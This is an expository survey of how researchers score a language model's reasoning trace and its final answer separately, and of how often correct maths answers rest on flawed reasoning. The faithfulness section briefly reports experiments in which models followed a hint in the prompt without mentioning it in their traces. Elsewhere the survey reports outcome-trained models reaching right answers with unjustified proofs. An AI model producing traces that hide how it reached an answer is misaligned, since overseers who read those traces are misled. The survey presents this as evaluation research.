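# Scoring a model's reasoning and its final answer separately, and what disagreement between the two scores shows

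## Two scores for one response

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually responds to a hard question by writing out some working and then stating an answer. Researchers call the working a *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought. It includes every step the model writes before its final answer, and a step may be a sentence, a line of algebra or a numbered item. Developers have models write traces mainly because this improves the answers, but somebody can also read and mark a trace, much as a teacher marks the working in an exam.

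An evaluator can therefore grade the same response twice. The *answer score* grades only the final answer, usually with a program that compares it to an *answer key*, the list of correct answers that comes with a test. Every answer in GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, is a whole number, so Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) could grade answers in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* by checking that two strings of digits matched. The *reasoning score* grades the trace, either step by step or as a whole. Grading the reasoning takes more effort, since a person or another model has to read the steps and decide whether they are correct.

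A response whose two scores point in opposite directions is a *disagreement case*.

### The four outcomes

Suppose the question asks for the area of a circle of radius 2, and the answer key gives 4π. The reasoning and the final answer can each be scored right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes, each shown here with a short response.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | *Both scores high.* "The area is πr². With r = 2 that is π × 4 = 4π. Answer: 4π." | *Sound reasoning with a wrong answer.* "The area is πr². With r = 2 that is π × 4 = 4π. Answer: 4." |
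| Flawed reasoning | *Correct answer with flawed reasoning.* "The area is 2πr. With r = 2 that is 2π × 2 = 4π. Answer: 4π." | *Both scores low.* "The area is 2πr². With r = 2 that is 2π × 4 = 8π. Answer: 8π." |

The response at the lower left uses the formula for circumference but still gets 4π, because πr² and 2πr are equal when r = 2. They are equal at no other positive radius. With a radius of 3, the same method gives 6π, while the area is 9π. Many papers call such a response a "false positive" because it passes the answer check despite faulty working. The response at the upper right has a correct derivation but drops the π in its final answer.

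Problems like the circle one also occur in school mathematics. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) describes a pupil who works out (−8) − (−5) by reasoning that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that, since there are negatives, the answer must be −3. That answer is correct, but the same rule fails on (−5) − (−8). Of the roughly 21,000 responses analysed in the paper, all from a mathematics teaching platform, expert raters had judged 60% to be correct with sound reasoning, 38% to be wrong, and 2% to be correct with flawed reasoning. Two question types supplied 71% of the last group, and in both, a common wrong method happens to give the right value for the numbers chosen. This doesn't happen with an equation like 2y = 24. So the number of correct answers with flawed reasoning depends on the questions as well as on who answers them.

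Errors in a model's reasoning can also cancel. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the made-up case of a trader who buys an item for $40 and sells it for $55. The trace computes the profit as $10, then adds an unexplained "$5 adjustment" and reaches the correct $15. The paper's example of the opposite disagreement is a model that derives the right value and then copies the wrong option from a multiple-choice list.

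Where a response falls in the table depends partly on the grader's rules. Uesato and colleagues count the final answer as the last step of the trace, so a wrong answer is itself a wrong step, and the cell for sound reasoning with a wrong answer is always empty. Graders also differ on what makes a trace flawed. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) looked for the first numbered step that states something untrue, whether it misreads the question, gets the physics or mathematics wrong, or misreports what an earlier step had established. They did not count trying and abandoning an approach as an error, but they did count any false claim made along the way. They also did not count a plausible claim as false merely because its proof was missing. *PertReason* (2026), a biology benchmark on how cells respond to perturbations, requires the model to list the regulatory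 links behind its prediction. The reasoning counts as correct if those links form a connected path and include at least half of the links in a reference mechanism. Changing that threshold would move some responses to a different part of the table.

### What two averages leave open

Evaluators often report the two scores as averages, but the difference between the averages gives only the minimum share of responses on which the scores disagree. If 80% of answers are correct and 75% of traces are sound, the scores disagree on at least 5% of responses and possibly as many as 45%.

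To see why, take 100 responses and let *x* be the number with both a correct answer and a sound trace. The totals then fix the other three cells:

- correct answer with flawed reasoning: 80 − *x*
- sound reasoning with a wrong answer: 75 − *x*
- wrong answer and flawed reasoning: 100 − *x* − (80 − *x*) − (75 − *x*) = *x* − 55

No cell can hold a negative number of responses, so *x* must be at most 75 by the second line and at least 55 by the third. The first line then gives between 5 and 25 correct answers with flawed reasoning. The total number of disagreements of both kinds is 155 − 2*x*, which is between 5 and 45.

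| Responses out of 100 | Least disagreement (*x* = 75) | Scores statistically independent (*x* = 60) | Most disagreement (*x* = 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, sound reasoning | 75 | 60 | 55 |
| Correct answer, flawed reasoning | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Wrong answer, sound reasoning | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| Wrong answer, flawed reasoning | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| All disagreement cases | 5 | 35 | 45 |

Counting the 20 wrong answers and 25 flawed traces gives the same limits. If every wrong answer comes with a flawed trace, the other 5 flawed traces belong to correct answers, so there are 5 disagreements. If no wrong answer comes with a flawed trace, all 45 failures are disagreements.

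Let *a* be the share of responses with correct answers and *s* the share with sound reasoning. Responses with correct answers but flawed reasoning make up at least max(0, *a* − *s*) of the total and at most min(*a*, 1 − *s*). The share of responses on which the two scores disagree lies between |*a* − *s*| and min(*a* + *s*, 2 − *a* − *s*). Equal averages therefore don't show that the scores agree on individual responses. If both averages are 80%, the scores could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 40% of responses.

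With both totals known, a count of any one cell gives the number of disagreements, but getting that count requires grading both parts of the same responses. Yeadon and colleagues did this for 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions, written by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found 154 correct answers and 130 traces without an error. Those totals are compatible with anywhere from 24 to 190 disagreements. The paired labels gave 24, the minimum, because all 83 wrong answers came with at least one false step. All 24 were correct answers with an error somewhere in the trace, and only two of those errors were substantive failures in the argument for the answer. The rest were slips that the model repaired or made while exploring, false side remarks, and miscalculations that left the result unchanged. A stricter definition of "flawed", limited to errors in steps that the answer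 needs, would give a smaller number.

The percentage also depends on the denominator. Those 24 solutions are 10% of all responses but 16% of correct answers. Uesato and colleagues report a "trace error rate", which is the share of correct answers with at least one wrong step. That rate and the answer score together are enough to calculate the size of the cell. If 80% of answers are correct and a tenth of those rest on flawed reasoning, the cell holds 8% of all responses.

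### Reward models, judges and best-of-N selection

Human grading of traces is slow and expensive, so other models now do much of it. A *reward model* is a model trained to score responses. Developers use its scores to choose among responses or to train another model.

An *outcome reward model* (ORM) learns from labels that record only whether the final answer was correct. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes it as taking in the problem and the complete response and returning a single number. This number differs from the answer score, which comes from comparing the answer with the key. A trained ORM has no key and predicts from the whole text whether the answer is right. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that the automatic check in their own ORM work at OpenAI labels a response with the right answer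 as correct even if its reasoning is flawed. An ORM trained on the circle problem would learn from the circumference response as a good example.

A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step of a solution. To compare whole solutions, its users have to combine the step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. Ten steps that each have a 95% chance of being right give a score of about 60%.

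A *model judge* is a general language model that an evaluator prompts to grade another model's response against stated criteria. It needs no special training and avoids the cost of human graders. However, its scores can be biased by a response's length and by its position among the responses being compared, according to *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026). A *generative reward model*, which falls between a model judge and a reward model, is trained to write a critique of a response before giving its verdict. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), this training typically checks only the verdict.

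Researchers commonly use and test all these graders with *best-of-N selection*. A model writes N responses to the same question, and the grader picks the one it scores highest. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), N ranges from 8 to 128. Researchers usually evaluate the grader by counting how often the selected response has the correct final answer, as Lightman and colleagues did, so best-of-N accuracy is an answer score. A reward model that picked the circumference response would get full credit for it.

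### Validity and faithfulness

A trace can be judged on its validity or its faithfulness, which the literature does not always distinguish. A trace is *valid* when its written steps follow from the question and from one another, and together support the answer. It is *faithful* when it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same distinction and suggests testing faithfulness by changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes too. If it rarely does, the trace is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

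Validity and faithfulness can occur separately. If a model used the circumference formula and wrote that down, its trace is invalid but may be faithful. If it reproduced "4π" from its training data and then wrote a textbook derivation around it, the trace is valid but unfaithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the trace, and unfaithful when the prompt influences the answer by a shortcut that bypasses the trace, even if the trace looks plausible. Such shortcuts do occur. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts experiments in which researchers put a hint about the answer into the prompt, and models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it in their traces.

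A reasoning score measures the validity of the written steps, because the grader sees only those steps and the question, and nothing from inside the model. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) explicitly acknowledges this limit, even though it used synthetic arithmetic problems in which a program could check every step. In one experiment, small models trained on traces from unrelated problems never produced a valid trace, yet they correctly answered 82% of problems that were no longer than those in training. Short problems account for much of that figure, and on longer problems the models did no better than a trivial guess. Still, the models were somehow computing correct answers that their written steps did not support. A low reasoning score therefore shows that the written argument is flawed, but not what the model did internally.

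A validity score is only as accurate as the grader's checks. The program Puduppully and colleagues used checked whether each step had the right quantities and correct arithmetic, but not whether it applied the right operation. A trace could add where it should have multiplied, pass as valid, and end in a wrong answer.

The term "faithfulness" can mislead readers of this literature. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, found that authors most often use it to mean consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which is close to validity. For example, Shukla and colleagues propose a "faithfulness score" and state that it does not evaluate the model's private computation.

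### Why an evaluator would want both

Scoring an answer requires a key, and a key exists only for questions that somebody has already answered. In ordinary use there is no key, because people mostly ask a model things they don't know. Lightman and colleagues noted that most of their test problems have final answers that are easy to check, but they did not expect this to hold in more complex domains. Even without a key, a competent reader can check the steps of a trace against the question and against each other.

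When a test has an answer key, the answer score catches wrong answers but misses correct answers with flawed reasoning. Uesato and colleagues therefore reported the two kinds of error separately. They had education in mind, where a pupil needs correct steps as well as a correct result. Nwadike and colleagues add the case of software agents, where a single bad intermediate step can spoil later actions even though the final answer happens to be right.

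Answer keys also contain mistakes. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of frontier models, and judged the official answer to be wrong or physically defective in 16 of them. A model that gets the physics right on such a question can be marked wrong, and someone has to read the trace to find that out.

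## How reasoning is scored

Evaluators can score reasoning with six kinds of instrument, which differ mainly in what the grader compares the reasoning trace with.

| Instrument | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Human marking | Question and trace, often with the correct answer | Position of the first wrong step, if any |
| Matching against reference steps | Trace and a list of the steps a solution needs | Share of those steps that the trace covers |
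| Rubric scoring by a model judge | Question, response, criteria and usually the correct answer | A grade on each criterion |
| Blinded judging | Response without the name of the system that wrote it | A reasoning grade from the judge and an answer grade from a program |
| Reference-free scoring | Question and trace only | A label on each step for whether earlier steps support it |
| Formal proof checking | A theorem and a proof in a formal language | Acceptance or rejection |

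### Human marking and reference steps

In the simplest procedure, a person reads the steps in order and records the first wrong one. Stopping there avoids deciding whether a correct calculation that uses an earlier wrong number counts as right. Lightman and colleagues had people label steps as positive, negative or neutral, and used the labels only up to the first error. But this procedure doesn't measure how much an error matters, and most of the errors that Yeadon and colleagues found in correct physics answers were harmless to the argument.

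Reference steps give the grader something more definite to look for. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents 150 mathematics problems, each with a human-written "skeleton" of two to ten claims that are enough to derive the answer. Three people with degrees in mathematics or related fields marked each trace out of 10. They gave up to 7 points for the share of skeleton steps it covered and 3 for a correct answer, then deducted up to a point each for repetition, an early first error and missing rigour.

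Adding the two parts together hides cases where they disagree. With a five-step skeleton, a correct answer with three of the steps gets 7.2 points before deductions, and a wrong answer with all five gets 7.

Zheng and colleagues also built an automated score that excludes the final answer. A model judge, Gemini 3 Pro, marks each step right or wrong against the skeleton, and the share of right steps becomes a score out of 10. The score then loses up to 3 points if the trace is longer or shorter than the skeleton, and up to 5 for an early first error. Of 996 responses with correct answers, 66 (6.6%) scored 3 or less.

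The score can't establish that these 66 were "lucky guesses", as the paper calls them. A trace with every step right cannot score below 7, so the judge must have rejected at least one step in each of the 66. But a ten-step trace for a problem with a five-step skeleton would score only 1 if the model made a slip in step 1 and corrected it in step 2. It would lose 1 point for the wrong step, 5 for the position of the error and 3 for length.

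Reference steps also work badly when a model finds a valid route that the list doesn't contain. Zheng and colleagues had a judge score solutions using their skeleton, then had the same judge work from only the problem and the final answer. The judge agreed more closely with human marks without the skeleton, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.61 against 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They suggest that the judge without the skeleton was more flexible about valid solutions that departed from it.

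### Model judges with a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria, either general or specific to one problem. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a general one. Its judge, GPT-4o-mini, receives the question, the response and the correct answer, and grades the trace from 1 to 5 on each of faithfulness (here meaning internal consistency), coherence, utility and factuality. The reasoning score is the average of the four grades, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Judging 13,500 traces cost about $12.

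One example asks for the greatest common factor of 6432 and 132, plus 11. The model first finds a factor of 4, then gets 12 by another method, writes that it is confused, repeats the work twice more and ends with the correct answer, 23. The judge gave it 2 on every criterion, for a reasoning score of 0.25. A grader who only checked whether the final argument holds would have passed it. Traces that solve a problem correctly and then repeat themselves at length can also score poorly, with 5 for factuality and 2 for everything else. So a general rubric measures the quality of the writing as well as the validity of the argument. The four grades are also not independent, since those for faithfulness, coherence and utility have rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with one another.

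Rubrics for single problems contain narrower questions. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one problem is to find xy + 1/(xy) given that x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4. Its rubric lists three steps: multiply the equations to get 12, expand the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy), and subtract 2 to get 10. It also lists a likely mistake, forgetting the 2. The judge answers yes or no to each item and names the step where it applies. GPT-5 wrote all the rubrics from its own correct and flawed solutions, so they may leave out valid methods that GPT-5 rarely uses.

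Xie and colleagues use a separate judge to check directly whether each step is correct. They tell the judge to assume that the earlier steps are right, so it marks an error only at the step where the error starts.

A judge may also favour a system it recognises, or let its view of the answer affect its grade for the reasoning. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with the first problem by hiding from the judge which method produced a response. The judge grades the reasoning behind answers to medical multiple-choice questions from 0 to 4, and a parser, a program that extracts the chosen option, grades the answer separately. On one of the five tests, two systems both answered 66.6% of questions correctly, but their reasoning scores were 41 and 51 out of 100.

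This design only partly separates the grades, because the judge receives the reference answer. The top grade requires reasoning that "supports the reference answer", so sound reasoning that ends in a wrong answer can't get it. The parser also has a weakness, since it presumably found no definite choice in most responses from an untuned model answering without search. That model scored 0.71% on one test, far below random guessing.

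### Scoring without a reference, and formal proof

Open-ended questions often have no reference answer, so *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) checks each part of the reasoning trace against earlier parts. A program splits the trace into segments and pairs each segment with small sets of earlier ones, including the question. A language model then labels whether each set entails the later segment, makes it plausible, contradicts it or does none of these. A search works backwards from each segment and counts it as supported only if some set of earlier segments supports it and every member of that set traces back to the question in the same way.

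This method catches claims introduced without support. Kohli and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't check facts, so it can't catch a false premise if the rest of the reasoning follows from it. They developed it because model judges that graded segments directly accepted too many problematic ones. On clinical traces labelled by physicians, those judges caught between 4% and 41% of the problematic segments.

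Formal proof checking is the strictest of the six methods. Somebody writes the claim as a precise theorem in a language such as Lean, and writes the proof as a series of steps that a small program checks against the rules of logic. The program rejects the whole proof if any step is invalid, so within the formal language a correct result can't rest on an invalid step.

The weak point is the translation from ordinary language. For example, one response in the previous section used the formula for circumference to find the area of a circle of radius 2. If the translator writes down only the response's arithmetic, 2π × 2 = 4π, Lean will accept it because the equation is true. Lean would reject the response only if the translation included the claim that the area of any circle is 2πr. Most reasoning is also hard to translate this way. Zheng and colleagues note that formal methods are hard to extend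 to problems in ordinary language that rely on intuition or unstated constraints.

### From step scores to one score

Many of these instruments score each step separately, so the evaluator needs a rule for combining the scores. Common rules are to take the lowest score, the product, the last score, or the average.

Suppose a circular lawn has a radius of 2 metres and turf costs $10 per square metre. A model works out the cost in five steps, and a grader estimates the probability that each is correct:

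1. The radius is 2 metres. (0.95)
2. The cost is the area times $10. (0.90)
3. The area of a circle is 2πr. (0.20)
4. With r = 2, the area is 4π square metres. (0.90)
5. The cost is 40π dollars. (0.95)

The trace reaches the correct answer, but step 3 is wrong. The table compares it with a sound twenty-step trace in which the grader scores each step at 0.90.

| | Lowest | Product | Last step | Mean |
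|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn trace, one wrong step in five | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Sound trace, twenty steps | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With a pass mark of 0.5, the last-step and mean rules both pass the lawn trace. The product rule fails both traces and scores the sound one lower than the lawn one, because multiplying penalises length. Only the lowest-score rule passes the sound trace and fails the lawn trace. But under this rule, a single mistake by the grader can make a good trace fail. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, independently, then 33% of sound twenty-step traces will contain at least one rejected step.

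The last-step rule makes more sense for a reward model that predicts, from everything written so far, whether the solution will succeed, because its last score already covers the whole trace. Used this way, though, the model works much like an outcome reward model. When the grader gives only 1 or 0 per step, the lowest score and the product are both 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise.

Averaging step scores gives credit for correct steps in a broken argument, which makes good and bad models look more alike. Zheng and colleagues trained a process reward model and averaged its step labels, and the worst model they tested still got 77% of the best model's score. Subtracting penalties for length and early errors raised the score's correlation with human marks from 0.604 to 0.633. Part of that gain probably arose because the human marking scheme also penalized early errors.

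### How well judges agree with people and with themselves

To validate their judge, Pathak and colleagues had ten people grade 50 responses each with the same rubric, without seeing the judge's grades. Over 2,000 pairs of grades, the judge's grade was within one point of the person's 78% of the time, and the rank correlation was 0.73. Two graders choosing at random on the five-point scale would be within one point 52% of the time, so this is a lenient test. Only one person graded each response, so the study did not measure how often two people would have agreed. The judge gave exactly the same grade as GPT-4o in 50% of cases and as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 41%.

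Agreement is higher on yes-or-no questions about a specific step. Xie and colleagues compared their judge's answers with those of two co-authors on 664 rubric items from 100 responses. The judge and the co-authors agreed on 89.3% of the items, with a kappa of 0.76. When both sides named the step an item applied to, they named the same one 80.7% of the time.

In the paper's stability test, the judge graded the same ten responses ten times each. Its verdicts agreed at a rate of 0.983 on whether a response met an item and 0.997 on which step it named. So the judge almost always names the same step again, but a person would name a different one in about a fifth of cases. Most of the disagreement with people must therefore be systematic, and averaging several runs of the judge would not remove it.

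Zheng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.64 between their judge's scores and the human marks on 2,100 traces. The human marks include the 3 points for a correct answer, so the correlation doesn't isolate how well the judge scores reasoning.

Two methods of scoring reasoning can also disagree. Pathak and colleagues compared their rubric scores with those of a process reward model and found a rank correlation of only 0.15 across all traces, but 0.78 among the traces where the generating model was most confident. A ranking of models by "reasoning quality" may therefore depend on the scoring method.

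### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Overall agreement isn't enough to correct a judge's results. An evaluator who wants to know how many correct answers rest on flawed reasoning needs two other numbers: the *detection rate*, which is the share of flawed traces that the judge flags, and the *false-alarm rate*, which is the share of sound traces that it flags by mistake. The flags come from both groups:

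observed rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose a judge with a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 16% of correct answers. The true rate of flawed reasoning among these answers is then (0.16 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), or 20%. Out of 1,000 correct answers, 200 have flawed reasoning, and the judge flags 120 of them. It also flags 40 of the 800 with sound reasoning, for a total of 160. The correction estimates how many answers have flawed reasoning but leaves the individual labels unchanged, so a quarter of the flagged answers have sound reasoning and 80 answers with flawed reasoning remain unflagged.

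Now suppose the detection rate is 50%, the false-alarm rate is 10%, and the judge flags 10% of responses. The formula gives a true rate of zero, because false alarms alone would produce that many flags. But the true rate could be higher because of sampling error. If the 10% came from 400 responses, its sampling error is about 3 percentage points either way. Dividing by 0.50 − 0.10 turns this into about 7 points, so a true rate of 7% would also fit the data.

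Small errors in the two rates also change the estimate a lot. In the first example, if the false-alarm rate were 10% rather than 5%, the estimate would drop from 20% to 12%. When the detection rate is close to the false-alarm rate, the formula is useless, because the judge flags sound and flawed traces about equally often. At the lowest detection rates that Kohli and colleagues found, around 4%, the judge catches so few flawed traces that the formula has almost no information to work from.

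Both rates must be measured on the kind of response under study, which here means correct answers whose reasoning someone has carefully checked. Judges tend to be more lenient when the answer is right, so a detection rate measured on all responses will usually be too high, which makes the corrected figure too low. If the result is a share of traces, the rates must also apply to whole traces, because a 2% false-alarm rate per step can become 33% per trace, as in the twenty-step example.

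### The objection from faithfulness

Even a perfect judge can grade only the written trace. Critics of reasoning scores object that the trace may not be what produced the answer, so a flaw in it may not be a flaw in the model's reasoning. The hint experiments described earlier show that the trace sometimes isn't what produced the answer.

One response is that on hard problems, some of the computation has to happen through the trace. Nwadike and colleagues point out that a language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so it can't carry out an unlimited search in a single step. Writing out intermediate results lets it continue from them. This is a good reason to think traces matter for problems that need many steps, but it applies less to questions a model can answer from memory. It also shows only that the model uses the text somehow, not that the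 text has the same meaning for the model as for a reader.

Responses with correct answers tend to have better reasoning traces. In Xie and colleagues' sample of 100 responses, those with correct answers contained 74% of the recommended steps, and those with wrong answers contained 25%. This counts against the idea that traces have no bearing on answers, but a model that understood a problem would probably write better steps and give a better answer even if neither caused the other.

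Another reply is to accept the objection but argue that it doesn't matter for many purposes, because people rely on the trace as a justification. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) takes this position. It scores only "expressed" reasoning and states that a score is not direct evidence of the model's internal process, its general competence or any benefit to patients. If a doctor reads a trace to decide whether to trust a recommendation, a false step can mislead the doctor whatever the model did internally.

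This reply is convincing only if somebody reads the trace. If a product shows its users only a summary, the same argument supports grading the summary. The reply also doesn't cover using reasoning scores to predict what a model will do next. If the model used the formula it wrote down in the circumference response, it should answer 6π for a circle of radius 3, but if it didn't, it may well answer 9π. As Jiang and colleagues note, finding out whether it used the formula takes a separate experiment, such as the step-changing test described in the previous section.

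## How often correct mathematical answers rest on flawed reasoning

Most measurements of correct answers with flawed reasoning come from mathematics, where a program can check the answers and experts can usually agree on whether a step is right. Researchers normally report the *flawed share*, the share of correct answers whose reasoning a grader judged flawed. It has ranged from 3.5% on grade-school problems to all 13 correct answers in a small sample from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Part of that range is due to harder questions, and much of the rest is due to stricter marking.

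### Measurements from 2022 to 2024

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) made an early count of correct answers with flawed reasoning in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, the paper that introduced Google's mathematics model Minerva. They read the 62-billion-parameter version's answers to questions from MATH, a set of school competition problems with five levels of difficulty, and counted reasoning as flawed if it was incomplete or incorrect. The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning was below 5% at levels 1 and 3, 10% at level 2, 15% at level 4 and 30% at level 5. The average was 8%, weighted by how often Minerva was right at each level.

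These are small samples. Every figure fits a count out of 20, so the 30% at level 5 probably means 6 of 20 answers, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 54%.

Lewkowycz and colleagues also sampled 256 answers per question from Minerva and looked at questions where the most common answer was wrong but exactly one sample was right. About 30% of those lone correct answers had flawed reasoning. Those flawed solutions still count toward pass@N, a metric that treats a question as solved if any of N samples has the correct answer. Minerva's pass@256 score was 84.5%, but after allowing for flawed solutions the team reported only that it was above 68%. In the same year, Uesato and colleagues measured the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning on grade-school problems as part of a training experiment, which a later section describes.

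Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected many more human labels, for solutions from twelve open models in the Qwen and LLaMA families. (This is a different team from the Zheng group behind the skeleton-based scores in the previous section.) Annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics looked for the first wrong step in each solution and had a reference solution to consult. Errors included wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts, and missing conditions or justifications that affect a solution's validity.

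| Question set | Level | Correct answers checked | With flawed reasoning | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | School competitions | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

For every model, a larger share of correct answers rested on flawed reasoning when the problems were harder, and no model was much worse than the others. The percentages come from a deliberate mix of weak and strong models, so they are not the rate for any one model.

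These figures may also be too low. The team kept a solution only if three annotators agreed on its label, and discarded the rest, about 30%. Annotators of a flawed solution had to agree on which step went wrong first, which is harder than agreeing that nothing went wrong, so the discarded solutions probably included a disproportionate number of flawed ones.

### A simple model of guessing

Harder questions would raise the flawed share even if flawed reasoning were no luckier on them. To see why, suppose that a share *s* of a model's traces are sound and always lead to the correct answer. The other traces are flawed, and each reaches the correct answer with probability *g*. Then

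share of correct answers = *s* + (1 − *s*)*g*

flawed share = (1 − *s*)*g* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*g*)

Guessing among four options gives *g* = 0.25. With open-ended answers, a wrong method seldom gives the right result, so *g* should be much lower, perhaps 0.02.

| Share of traces that are sound | Flawed share if *g* = 0.25 | Flawed share if *g* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| 0.4 | 27.3% | 2.9% |
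| 0.1 | 69.2% | 15.3% |

When *s* drops from 0.8 to 0.4, the flawed share rises more than fourfold in both columns, because fewer sound traces produce correct answers and there are more flawed traces that might reach one.

The same formula accounts for Minerva's rare successes. If a model reasons soundly on a question once in 500 attempts, and a flawed attempt reaches the right answer once in 1,000, then a third of its correct answers will rest on flawed reasoning, even though flawed attempts almost never succeed. Pass@N gives credit for this kind of question.

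*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested three general-purpose LLaMA models and three Qwen models specialised in mathematics. The questions came from MATH, Omni-MATH and the AIME, a US competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Human graders looked for skipped steps and errors of logic, calculation or concept, but could ignore minor slips that left the answer unchanged. The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning rose with the difficulty of the question set and was substantially higher under pass@N than under best-of-N selection. Sampling more responses for the reward model to choose from raised accuracy but did not remove the gap between the automatic and human scores.

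One of Wang and colleagues' results doesn't fit the guessing model so easily. On the AIME, Llama-3.1-70B had a higher flawed share than Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is less than a fortieth of its size. They attribute this mainly to the larger model's skipped steps and logical errors. In one example, it gives the correct answer to an AIME problem with no intermediate calculation. The flawed share thus depends on how much working a model writes down as well as on how well it solves problems.

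### Luck or strict marking?

*g* can also be calculated from a paper's results if the paper reports how many traces were flawed and how many of those had a correct answer. It is the second number divided by the first. If *g* is far above the chance of a lucky guess, many of the "flawed" traces contained a method that works.

The synthetic arithmetic problems of Puduppully and colleagues allow a fairly clean test, because a program checked every step and the chance of a lucky answer is known. All answers lie between 0 and 22, and always answering 0 would be right about 15% of the time. On the hardest problems, which needed more steps than any in training, their small model answered 58% correctly, and 31.6% of those correct answers had invalid traces. About 40% of all responses were therefore correct with a valid trace, and 18% were correct with an invalid one. If every valid trace led to a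 correct answer, the remaining 60% of traces were invalid, and *g*, the share of invalid traces that reach a correct answer, is 18/60, or about 30%. That is twice the rate for always answering 0. If *g* had been 15%, about 19% of correct answers would have had invalid traces.

Part of the excess may come from how strict the checker is. More than half of the invalid traces behind correct answers passed every check on form and arithmetic, and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. Such a step can still give the right result. In the paper's example, a trace adds the number of manatees in a marsh instead of the number of salivary glands in a manatee. Both numbers are 21, so the result doesn't change, but the checker rejects the trace.

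Marking standards matter much more in olympiad mathematics. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with rewards for correct final answers. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience reviewed each solution in three rounds. They accepted the reasoning only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps, with no logical gaps. The problems came from the IMO, the preliminary round of the China Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenMathReasoning, a training set with problems from an online forum.

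| Questions | Correct answers | Flawed among these | Flawed share | All flawed traces | Implied *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, preliminary round (59) | 52 | 24 | 46% | 31 | 77% |
| OpenMathReasoning (56) | 52 | 22 | 42% | 26 | 85% |
| IMO (31) | 13 | 13 | 100% | 31 | 42% |
| All (146) | 117 | 59 | 50% | 88 | 67% |

(The paper's introduction gives 57.7% as the flawed share for OpenMathReasoning, but according to its results table that is the share with sound reasoning.)

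All 58 sound traces ended in a correct answer, as the guessing model assumes. But guessing would not produce correct answers to olympiad problems 77% of the time. Most of the flawed traces must have used something that reliably produced the answer without proving it, such as finding a pattern in small cases, which Guo and colleagues list among their error types. Or the models may have memorized the answers, since IMO problems and their solutions are easy to find online.

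The ProcessBench result probably has a similar explanation. ProcessBench sampled equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so we can't recover *s* from its data. But if a model got 30% of Omni-MATH questions right and 51.8% of those answers had flawed reasoning, *g* would be about 18%. That is high for open-ended olympiad answers, and the annotators counted missing justifications as errors.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) compared models on the same 112 final-answer problems, under the same marking rules. The problems came from MathArena, a benchmark built from 2025 competitions. The researchers asked the models for full solutions, and judges decided whether each solution with a correct final answer was a valid proof. The judges had competed at the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it, and their guidelines allowed minor omissions.

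Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar answer scores, but requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's score by only 8% and o3's by almost 30%. The paper also reports that only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof, but does not make clear whether this means all its answers or only the correct ones. The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning was therefore between 30% and 40% for o3, depending on the reading, and around 10% for Gemini. Under either reading, more than half of o3's flawed solutions still had the right answer, which is again too many to be luck. The problems were also too recent for o3 to have memorised them, so it evidently had ways of finding answers that its written solutions did not justify.

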